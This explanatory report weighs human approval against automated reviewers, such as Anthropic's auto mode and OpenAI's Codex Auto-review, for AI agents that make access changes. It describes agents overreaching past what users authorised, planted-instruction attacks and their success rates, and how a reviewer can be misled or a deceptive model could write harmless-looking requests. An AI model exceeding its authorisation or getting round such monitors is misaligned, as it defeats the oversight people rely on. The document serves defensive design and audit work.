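In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic reported an experiment that compared human approval with its automated reviewer, auto mode. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command was harmless because only the text had changed.

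The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error for their refusal rate is about two percentage points either way.

Auto mode blocked 937 commands, of which the testers refused 137 and approved 800. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, about 5%, leaving 110 that neither stopped. A company that used both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than with auto mode alone. People who knew that a filter had already checked each command might have caught even fewer, because they could have relied on it.

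Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have clicked through quickly from the start. Choosing the moment of the swap at random would help rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

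Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue also can't explain most of the misses. If that early rate is representative, reviewers would still approve most dangerous commands if shorter queues were the only change.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study while making auto mode the default in its product. The outside vendor's involvement makes miscounting less likely, but it doesn't protect against a design that favours the product. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side refused in the experiment. Readers need that number to interpret the 89% figure, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

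The testers had little reason to worry about damage because they were working in a test environment, not on their own systems. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. An administrator who could lock out their own colleagues would probably read more carefully, so 13.6% may underestimate how often that person would catch a harmful action. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being observed, which may have made them more attentive than usual.

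The choice of commands could skew the figure in the opposite direction. Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands, and auto mode is designed to block destructive and irreversible actions. Harmful access requests often look as ordinary as Tom's did, so both people and auto mode might miss more of them.

Anthropic also compared real user sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users had chosen their own settings, so those who approved manually may have been doing riskier work.

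Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Granting an administrator role or changing the sign-in policy for all staff carries similar stakes, so the study is a poor argument for removing the approver from those decisions.

### Habit, deadlines and trust

Salerno and colleagues' October 2026 study helps explain why experienced people approve requests without reading them. In the survey, 20.6% of respondents said they approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar.

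Deadlines have a similar effect on people who know the risks. An interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said he would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Another often approved requests because he was rushing to finish. An IAM approver may feel this pressure on someone else's behalf, for example when Priya writes that Tom's audit starts in ten minutes.

Trust reduces attention too. Of the respondents, 57.0% were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 31.8% paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably. Paying less attention is reasonable when the next task resembles the earlier ones, but risky when an agent that has handled mailing lists for months requests its first administrator role, because its record contains no such requests.

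In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they did so for unexpected requests. These figures are also self-reported, but they suggest that consequential requests should look different from routine ones and arrive separately.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Software that learned from such approvals could turn a lapse in attention into a permanent rule, as access recommendations based on past decisions can.

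### Fewer prompts do not guarantee more care

Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions, taking about eight seconds per decision.

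Another group saw only ten prompts because a model had already allowed eight actions that were part of the task. They blocked 53.9% of the same seven actions. The difference could easily be due to chance, but nothing suggests that fewer prompts made them more careful. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and received about 11 prompts each. When one of the seven actions came up for approval, they accepted it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt.

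Yan's experiment can't explain this last result. Participants who set rules might have assumed that the rules had already filtered out anything serious. They had also chosen which kinds of action would produce a prompt, so the groups weren't reviewing quite the same set of actions. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so a reviewer's sense of control is poor evidence of protection.

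Eighteen actions are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the result mainly shows that people can approve unwanted actions even when they aren't tired. Some of the extra actions were also mild, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone approved.

### Evidence from access reviews

The most direct evidence from identity and access management (IAM) comes from access reviews. For *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten IAM experts what share of permissions in medium and large organisations is excessive, and their average estimate was 22.8%. The paper also cites a real case in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of permissions (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021, *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*).

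If 22.8% of the permissions in that case were excessive and every revocation was correct, the reviewers caught about 5% of the excessive permissions. But the 22.8% estimate came from different people and may not fit that organisation. If only 2% of its permissions were excessive, the same reviewers could have caught 60% of them. The case suggests that reviewers approve too much, but it doesn't give a reliable catch rate.

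Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the right answers. They gave 102 students, most of whom studied business informatics or IT security, a one-page description of a fictional marketing department. Each student reviewed 160 permissions, half of them excessive, in an average of 22 minutes. For one group the software preselected "keep" for every permission, for another "remove", and for a third nothing.

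Judging by the published error rates, the students without a preselected answer removed about 75% of the excessive permissions and about 10% of the legitimate ones. Preselecting an answer saved time but had no significant effect on overall quality. Students still removed roughly three-quarters of the excessive permissions for which the preselected answer was wrong. This is encouraging, but the students had all the information they needed, and their decisions didn't affect anyone's real access.

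Managers work under different incentives. A manager who wrongly removes access soon gets a complaint from the employee and takes the blame, while wrongly keeping it may go unnoticed, and everyone who approved it before shares the responsibility. Baumer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason real reviewers keep so much access in place. Someone reviewing an agent's request for new access faces similar pressure, because Priya will complain about a refusal but the 640 employees whose pay records are exposed may never hear about an approval.

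Approval requests that lapse when nobody answers have an advantage over access reviews, where inaction often leaves excessive access in place. Letting a request lapse prevents the harm, though it also delays legitimate work.

### What a trained approver might achieve

The experiments produced very different catch rates:

| Reviewers | Unwanted or harmful items | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid software testers | One command in a session | 13.6% |
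| 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt | 6 of 12 requests | 45.0% |
| 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| 34 students reviewing permissions | 80 of 160 permissions | About 75% |

The volunteers took part in the interface experiment by Hossain and colleagues. The testers had the lowest catch rate and were the only group for whom harmful items were rare. People who see a harmful request every minute or two learn to expect another. However, the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and definitions of harm, so rarity may explain only part of the gap in catch rates.

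A trained IAM approver with a few consequential requests a day has the advantage over the testers of knowing the systems, being accountable for the result and having time to look up what access a group grants. But harmful requests would be rare for the approver too, and less obvious than the testers' dangerous commands. There is no sound way to combine these differences into one number, so a company should plan for a wide range of catch rates, perhaps from 15% to 75%. It should avoid relying on the upper end until it has tested its own approvers with harmless imitations of bad requests.

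An approver's confidence is an unreliable sign of how well they have reviewed an action. Baumer and colleagues' students judged their performance fairly accurately, while Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were often confident about code that contained defects. The students had a document that settled every case, which may be why they could tell how well they had done. An approver who can't see which folders a group gives access to may not know what they have missed.

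### Four hundred requests a day

Suppose an IAM team's agents produce 400 approval requests a day, one reviewer handles them all, and each takes 30 seconds. That adds up to 12,000 seconds, or 3.3 hours of continuous decisions. If 1% of the requests are harmful, the reviewer will face four of them. The number that pass depends on the catch rate:

| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Harmful requests approved per day | Per 20-day month |
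|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Testers after 50 or more prompts | 3.8 | 76 |
| 13.6% | All testers | 3.5 | 69 |
| 45% | Volunteers with a conventional prompt | 2.2 | 44 |
| 75.8% | Volunteers with the clearest display | 1.0 | 19 |

Thirty seconds is barely enough to read a well-designed request, and leaves no time to open the ticket or ask a question. If a proper check takes five minutes, 400 requests a day need more than 33 hours of work, or at least four people doing nothing else. At 30 seconds each, the same requests take only 3.3 hours, so a manager might conclude that one person can handle them.

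Dividing the requests among more reviewers would help little if they reviewed them the same way. If a reviewer catches 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 and 5% after that, as the testers' results might suggest, one person handling all 400 would catch 6.5% overall and let about 3.7 harmful requests through each day. Eight people with 50 each would let through about 3.3, so the seven extra reviewers would stop one more harmful request every two or three days.

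Reducing the number of requests gives the same reviewer more time for each. Five-minute checks on 40 requests take 3.3 hours, the same as 30-second checks on 400. Suppose the team sorts its actions so that three of the four harmful requests are among those 40, and the reviewer catches 60% of those three. About 2.2 harmful actions a day would still go ahead, including the one that nobody reviewed, compared with 3.5 before. The gain depends on how well the team sorts the requests, because if only one of the four harmful ones reached the reviewer, about 3.4 a day would still go ahead.

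### Limits on volume, rotation and response time

No experiment has established how many requests an approver can handle safely. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewer fatigue as a design limit, but its fatigue curve comes from a simulation, and it leaves fitting the curve to real reviewers for future work. It also points out that one person cannot serve as the reviewer for many agents. A team should therefore limit the total number of requests each reviewer receives from all agents, because ten agents that each stay within a modest limit can still overwhelm one person.

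A reviewer who has *T* minutes a day for approvals and needs *m* minutes for a proper check can handle at most *T* ÷ *m* requests a day. With 90 minutes and five-minute checks, that is 18. The team also needs spare capacity for absences and busy days. For example, 40 requests a day take 200 minutes to check, and four reviewers with 90 minutes each have 360. If one is away, the other three have 270 minutes and spend 74% of them on checks. A team of three with one person away would have only 180 minutes, so its backlog would grow.

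When the queue reaches its limit, the agent should wait. Otherwise the reviewer has to speed up, which the limit is meant to prevent. If the queue stays full, the team has to hire reviewers, narrow what the agent does or reconsider which actions need approval.

**Rotation.** If four reviewers share 40 requests a day, each gets about ten. Two sittings of five would take around 25 minutes each and keep every reviewer far below the 50 prompts at which the testers did worst, though nobody has measured how quickly attention recovers between sittings. Baumer and colleagues recommend spreading access reviews across more people and splitting long ones into parts, because their students found longer reviews more demanding. Rotation could also keep reviewers from growing too comfortable with one agent. A small group of owners would still be better than a large pool of people who lack the authority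 or knowledge to judge the requests.

**Response time.** Very fast decisions are worth checking. Six of Baumer and colleagues' students finished all 160 permissions in six minutes or less, about two seconds each, and on average they made the access rights less accurate. With only six people, one careless student could account for much of that. Among all the students, time spent was not significantly related to quality, so making everyone wait 30 seconds before clicking would probably achieve little. If someone approves an administrator role within five seconds, it would be better to have a colleague review it before activation, without assuming that the first approver was wrong.

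The deadline for answering a request should depend on when delay starts to cause harm. For routine access, a deadline of the end of the next working day would let reviewers work in two sittings and ignore notifications in between. Urgent requests can go to a person on call, but the requester should have to explain the urgency, and a busy project is not a sufficient reason. Managers should not reward reviewers for clearing the queue quickly, because the fastest way to clear it is to approve everything.

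## Letting rules and automated reviewers decide routine requests

A team that cuts its reviewers' queue from 400 requests a day to 40 still has to decide the other 360. Fixed rules can settle many of them. Some of the rest can go to an *automated reviewer*, a model or classifier that allows, blocks or escalates an agent's action in place of a person. Neither method slows down as the queue grows, but a badly worded rule causes the same error every time it applies, and a model can misjudge what somebody authorised.

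### The order of decision

A system should check its prohibitions first, then its narrow permissions, and send whatever remains to an automated reviewer or a person. The order matters because one action can match several rules. Suppose an IAM agent may add new employees to their department's group but may never change a group that carries administrator rights. If the IT operations group carries those rights, a request to add a new hire to it matches both rules. A system that checked permissions first would add the new hire without ever checking the prohibition.

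According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, Claude Code checks *deny* rules first, then *ask* rules, which prompt the user for approval, and then *allow* rules. The first match decides, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. This is inconvenient for anyone who needs the exception, but it prevents people from loosening a ban by adding a rule elsewhere.

For an IAM agent, the order could look like this:

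| Order | Check | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prohibition | Disable logging | Refuse |
| 2 | Mandatory approval | Grant an administrator role | Wait for two approvers |
| 3 | Narrow permission | Reset a verified employee's password | Run and notify |
| 4 | Automated reviewer | Change the settings of a mailing list | Run, refuse or send to a person |
| 5 | Nothing has settled it | An operation that nobody has classified | Wait for a person |

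The second check keeps the automated reviewer from approving actions that the team has reserved for people. Claude Code's ask rules do this by running before its automated reviewer, and Anthropic's configuration guide recommends them for anyone who wants a human checkpoint. But the approval prompt goes to the person using the agent, and in access management that person is often the requester. A company would still need a separate workflow to get approval from the resource's owner.

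Anthropic also warns that a deny rule for a shell command matches the text the agent usually writes and may not match the same program started another way, so it doesn't treat such rules as a security boundary. This is less of a problem for an IAM agent that calls named operations, but the surest way to prevent an action is still to give the agent a credential that can't perform it.

### How one broad permission defeats the rest

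A team tired of approving a nightly clean-up script might allow the agent to run any script in its maintenance folder. A script can do anything the agent's credentials permit. If the agent writes one in that folder that grants an administrator role, the software runs it because the folder is allowed. The rule requiring two approvers for administrator roles then applies only if the receiving application also enforces it.

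Software developers often write rules like this. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff let its coding agent, Codex, run every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions switched off.

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated reviewer, suspends allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. Anthropic accepts that its list of such rules is incomplete. Narrower rules stay in force, so a permitted command may still accept a destructive option that whoever wrote the rule didn't think of. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends all allow rules for shell commands and sends nearly all those commands to the reviewer. It makes sense for an agent that can reach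 live systems, where a short delay does little harm.

Small configuration errors can also remove protection. An administrator who adds a company rule to one of the reviewer's lists must include the entry `"$defaults"`. Without it, the new list replaces the built-in one, so adding a single rule about the payroll system could remove the standard blocks on production deployments. A developer can also add an exception that overrides some of the organisation's blocks. Only deny rules in centrally managed settings cannot be overridden this way. Claude Code has a command that prints the rules in force, and the company should run it after each change.

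Where the settings are stored also matters. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code ignores an instruction to start in auto mode if it comes from a project's own settings files. Otherwise, anyone who could edit the project, possibly including the agent, could change who reviews the agent's actions.

A narrow permission specifies the operation, the permitted targets, a limit and an end date, as in "Reset passwords for accounts with no administrator role, after the identity check, up to 20 an hour, until 31 March." Before adding a rule, its author should work out the worst action it would allow.

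### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic describes an internal case that resembles an access request. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it reached for a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the action. In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, such a request goes through these steps:

1. **User rules.** The software applies any deny, ask or allow rules. Suppose none match.
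2. **Safe actions.** A fixed list lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. Granting a role isn't one of them.
3. **Project files.** Edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, because developers can inspect and undo them through version control. Granting a role isn't a file edit either.
4. **First stage of the classifier.** A model answers yes or no to blocking the action, without reasoning, and has instructions to lean towards blocking. Most actions pass here.
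5. **Second stage.** If the first stage flags the action, the model examines the same input again and reasons step by step. It checks the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user authorised. The user asked for read-only access, so the model blocks the role.
6. **Refusal.** The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. It might propose a read-only role or ask the user.

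The classifier has more than twenty default block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, crossing trust boundaries and bypassing review. Several match the earlier list of forbidden IAM actions, including disabling logging and changing the agent's own permissions. A user can override most blocks by asking for the exact action. "Force-push this branch" authorises overwriting the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" does not. The built-in rule against sending data to outsiders has no such exception, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

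Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. In the March design, the software ended the process instead if no user was present.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This way, a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway the decision, and instructions planted in the results can't reach the classifier. When Anthropic tried including both, accuracy on overeager actions fell. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

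This design has a serious drawback for access management. In Tom's case, the request was dangerous because Finance-Shared opens 12 folders, one of which holds payroll records. An agent would get both facts from tool results, which the classifier doesn't receive. The classifier would have Priya's message and a command to add one account to one group, and could easily treat them as matching. Anthropic has since supplied the classifier with some facts about coding projects, such as whether a repository is public. An IAM team would have to supply equivalent facts, preferably from its access records.

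A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning for the agent. The classifier also checks tasks that one agent hands to another, because the second agent treats the first one's instructions as if they came from the user, so a task nobody requested would look authorised. When the results come back, another check can attach a warning but doesn't discard them.

### What Anthropic's figures mean

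Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' ordinary actions, on real actions in which the agent had gone too far, and on invented attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Invented leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample is also selective, because the 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. It excludes harm that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also be more likely to miss.

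In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might have approved a similar action earlier but not this one. The problem is worse in access management, where even explicit consent may come from someone without the authority to give it. Fixed rules should therefore check the requester's authority before a model assesses their intentions.

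The second stage almost eliminates wrong refusals, but it also allows some harmful actions that the first stage caught. That suits a programmer who wants few interruptions, but an IAM team might prefer to have a person review the actions that only the first stage would block. Suppose the team's agents propose 400 routine changes a day, four of them harmful, and Anthropic's rates apply. Both stages together would block about 3.3 of the four and wrongly block 1.6 harmless changes. Another 32 or so changes would fail the first stage and pass the second. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 2.7 hours a day, and a reviewer who catches 60% of harmful changes would stop one more every four days. That is about 11 hours of work per harmful change stopped, which is worthwhile if the change exposes payroll but not if it only affects mailing lists.

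The person should review these disputed changes in addition to the automatic block. If the team instead blocked nothing automatically and sent everything the first stage flagged to the same reviewer, it would stop only about 2.2 of the four.

The limit on refusals also matters. If an agent kept retrying a harmful action and each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 43% after three attempts and 98% after 20. The classifier would probably judge similar attempts alike, so the real figures should be lower. Even so, a team could reasonably call in a person after one refusal if the action involves access.

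### Later tests and wider use

Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a UK safety company, attack the classifier. Apollo inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. A company that updates its reviewer should therefore rerun its old tests as well as add new ones.

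The 7% and 17% figures come from different kinds of cases, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17%. The invented attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and a malicious action can be easier to recognise than a helpful one that goes slightly too far.

Evidence from real use also favours auto mode. In the comparison of flagged sessions described earlier, it did better than manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested, though users had chosen their own mode.

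Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for several paid plans in August 2026, after Anthropic ran a comparison with 1,053 testers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, it is the starting mode on every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor from version 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

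Anthropic notes that its published data apply specifically to Claude Code. Version control makes a bad code edit easy to undo, but an assistant that works with email and shared documents has no equivalent, so the same rates may not apply to it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### When the request is ambiguous

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on ambiguous requests. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests involve no attacker, and they vary in how specific they are, how many items they might cover and whether they concern a live system.

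Each request has a fixed correct answer. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorises cancelling the user's job for that ticket, but not similarly named jobs that belong to other people or tickets. The researchers could therefore check every action against a list of permitted targets.

The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of the unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions.

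Part of the 81% comes from unsafe actions that the classifier never received. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows by design, and 51 of these were unsafe. The classifier judged the other 160 actions and missed 64 of the 91 unsafe ones (70.3%). Exempting file edits makes sense if a developer reviews the files before anything uses them, but much less sense if a file controls a live system. A company that stores its access policies in files should therefore require a separate activation step before an edited policy takes effect.

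The results differ from Anthropic's 17% mainly because the tests contain different cases. Anthropic collected actions in which the agent had overreached during ordinary work. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the decision often depended on who owned an item or which ticket it belonged to. The classifier doesn't receive the tool results that would show this. Ji and colleagues also counted the file edits. They warn against comparing the two rates directly and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's.

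The benchmark is limited to one model, four invented settings, one run per request and the version of auto mode available in April 2026. One task, deleting stored files, produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, the miss rate would be 64%, which is still high. Another Claude model labelled the actions as safe or unsafe, and a human checker agreed with 44 of the 50 labels they checked.

Auto mode was more cautious with live systems, but not much more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% in low-risk settings to 74.7% in high-risk ones, while the share of safe actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, so the reviewer made little difference on these requests.

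An IAM agent will often face this kind of ambiguity. A manager might write "give Sam access to the sales folder" at a company with three Sams and two sales folders. A classifier that receives only the message and an account number can't tell whether the agent picked the right ones. The workflow should have the manager choose from a list before the request goes to any reviewer. Fixed code can then check that the account and folder match the manager's choice.

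A command can also do more than the user expects even when the target is clear. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such cases in a test of auto mode with a substitute classifier model. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a particular tool, which also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The classifier allowed both commands because they were exactly what the user had requested.

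*Shall We Approve?* addresses this by running the command in an isolated copy first and giving the reviewer a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough to justify blocking the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part of the update it needed. The isolated run added about half a second to each allowed command. For an access change, a similar report could list everything the account could open afterwards. In Tom's case, it would have shown the payroll folder to an automated reviewer as well as to a person.

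### OpenAI's Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released its own automated reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as connect to the internet, a separate Codex agent reviews the request. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* says this changes the reviewer but gives the main agent no new permissions.

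Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox without review. Of the other 720, Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

The sandbox accounts for most of the actions that needed no review, and access management has no close equivalent. An agent can draft a policy in isolation, but a change to group membership takes effect on the live system. Nearly every change an IAM agent makes would therefore fall among the 720. An IAM team can expect its reviewer to handle a much larger share of the work, and OpenAI's rate of interruptions may not apply.

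Auto-review's agent receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It sees the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything, so it could in principle discover that Finance-Shared opens the payroll folder, though it rarely does such lookups. However, because it sees tool results, misleading text in them can reach it too.

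On invented cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions. The 99.3% figure covers only running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, although they thought many of the additional misses weren't serious. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which was measured on real actions.

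In May 2026, the documentation described a limit similar to Anthropic's. Codex stops its current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can override a refusal, but only for that exact action and one retry. The reviewer still examines the retry and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block. This is a good model for access requests, because an exception for one group doesn't become permission to change others.

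Trębacz and colleagues attacked their own system and found that Auto-review could be misled into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of reviewer to provide guarantees. They also say it can't prevent deliberate deception. A model that hid its aims could write a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. The reviewer is a separate agent from Codex, but the two may miss the same problems, and a fixed rule would be a more independent check.

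Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in July 2026 on 72 scenarios with planted instructions, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The comparison shows more about the models than about their reviewers, because attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with no reviewer, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate without a reviewer was 19.03%, so Auto-review stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so both they and the April figures may not describe the current product.

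### When people write the rules themselves

Yan's August 2026 experiment with 113 participants also tested whether people could protect themselves by making decisions in advance. Before the simulated day began, the group that wrote rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

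People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that went beyond the user's request, and those who reviewed only the actions a model referred to them blocked 53.9%. The group that wrote rules blocked the fewest. After adjustment for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that reviewed every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group that reviewed only referred actions, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

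The rules did little because most of them didn't decide anything. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for every category. The seven overreaching actions came up 245 times in this group:

| Rule | Times it applied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | All blocked |
| Allow | 15 | All went ahead |
| Ask | 199 | Participants approved 133 and refused 66 |

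Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, which happened only because they said yes when asked. The clearest missed opportunity was in the private information category. Neither of its two actions was part of the user's request, so "never" would have blocked both without obstructing any useful work. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Their choice was understandable because they couldn't have known which actions would come up. An IAM team, by contrast, can check a proposed rule against last month's requests.

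Yan first assigned participants at random, then recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone to bring its size closer to that of the others. These later recruits made up 19 of the group's 35 members, and they may differ from the people recruited earlier. However, they don't explain the result, because the gap between writing rules and approving every action was even larger, at 25.0 points, among the 94 participants from the initial random assignment.

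In the group with the model's help, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. Blocking everything the model referred would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions that the user needed. The model made only one fixed decision for each of 18 scripted actions, so this isn't a reliable catch rate. But it does show that a correct warning can lose much of its value when a person makes the final decision, particularly if the prompt looks the same as any other. When an automated reviewer objects to an access request, the approver should see the objection and have to answer it.

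Yan suggests that software could notice repeated approvals and offer a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. This would reduce prompts, but it could also turn careless approvals into a permanent rule, a risk that Salerno and colleagues warned about. An IAM team could base such rules only on approvals that a second person has checked, and have the resource's owner confirm each rule. Yan also suggests a short countdown before a reversible action, during which the user can cancel it. This would suit a change to a mailing list's settings, but it would be a poor way to grant access because an owner who was away from their desk would approve the request by doing nothing.

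## Auditing the control and meeting outside requirements

A company that divides requests among rules, automated reviewers and people still has to check whether the arrangement works. An auditor can trace past changes back to the decisions behind them to see whether any bypassed the approval step. The auditor can also send in test requests whose right answer is already known to see how well the approvers judge them.

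### What the record should contain

For each access change, the auditor needs eight pieces of information:

| Field | What it should hold | Which system writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its own identifier, model version and configuration | Access workflow |
| Requester | The signed-in account and the original instruction, word for word | Access workflow |
| Approver | The account, how the person authenticated and why they had authority at the time | Approval application |
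| Displayed proposal | A copy of the screen the approver saw | Approval application |
| Policy version | The rules in force and the one that applied | Access workflow |
| Decision | Approve, edit, refuse, reassign or lapse, with the times of delivery, opening and answer | Approval application |
| Executed action | The exact command, with the digest that ties it to the approval | Provisioning service |
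| Result | What the account could open before and after | Target system |

The displayed proposal is easy to overlook. A digest identifies the request that the approver signed but not how the screen described it. Suppose the approval screen called Finance-Shared "a finance group" in March, and the company improved the description in May to list all 12 folders. An auditor who opens the old request in June would see a much clearer description than the approver saw, and might unfairly blame the approver.

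Policies change, so the auditor has to judge each decision by the rules that applied when it was made. If an automated reviewer took part, the record should also include its version and its answer.

The requester's words and the agent's proposal need separate fields so the auditor can compare them. Kotz's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* summarises a similar request from two industry coalitions for durable logs that clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

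The log should never contain passwords or tokens, because anyone who reads it could use them.

### Comparing the agent's account with the target system's log

The *target system* is the application that the change affects, such as the company's file storage. It writes its own log when it accepts a command, whatever the agent later reports. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating the agent's report as a claim and keeping the target system's log out of the agent's reach. It adds that when a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps, but the customer still has its own systems' logs.

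The target system's log usually records which account made a change, but not who requested it or what an approver saw. An agent with an administrator role might also be able to edit the log. The company should therefore copy entries promptly to a separate store that neither the agent nor the target's administrators can change.

The auditor should start with every permission change in the target's log and look for the matching approval, because starting with the approvals and checking that each one ran correctly would miss any change that had no approval. The auditor should then repeat the check from the approvals to find any that never took effect.

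Logs also have to be kept long enough to cover incidents that are discovered or reported late. TechRadar warns that companies typically keep them for 90 days and gives three examples of such delays. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach. Keeping records of approvals and permission changes for a year would have covered all three delays.

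### Reconstructing a disputed grant

Suppose that on 8 June a payroll clerk finds that Tom, the outside auditor, opened the payroll folder on 6 March. The owner of Finance-Shared says she approved access only to the price list. The agent's summary of the ticket reads, "Owner approved. Tom has access."

The records for 3 March contain these entries:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:42 | Access workflow | The agent proposes adding Tom to Finance-Shared. Version 12 of the policy sends the request to the owner. |
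| 10:55 | Approval application | The owner opens a screen that lists 12 folders, including payroll. |
| 10:58 | Approval application | She replaces the proposal with read access to the price list until 14 March, and signs the new request. |
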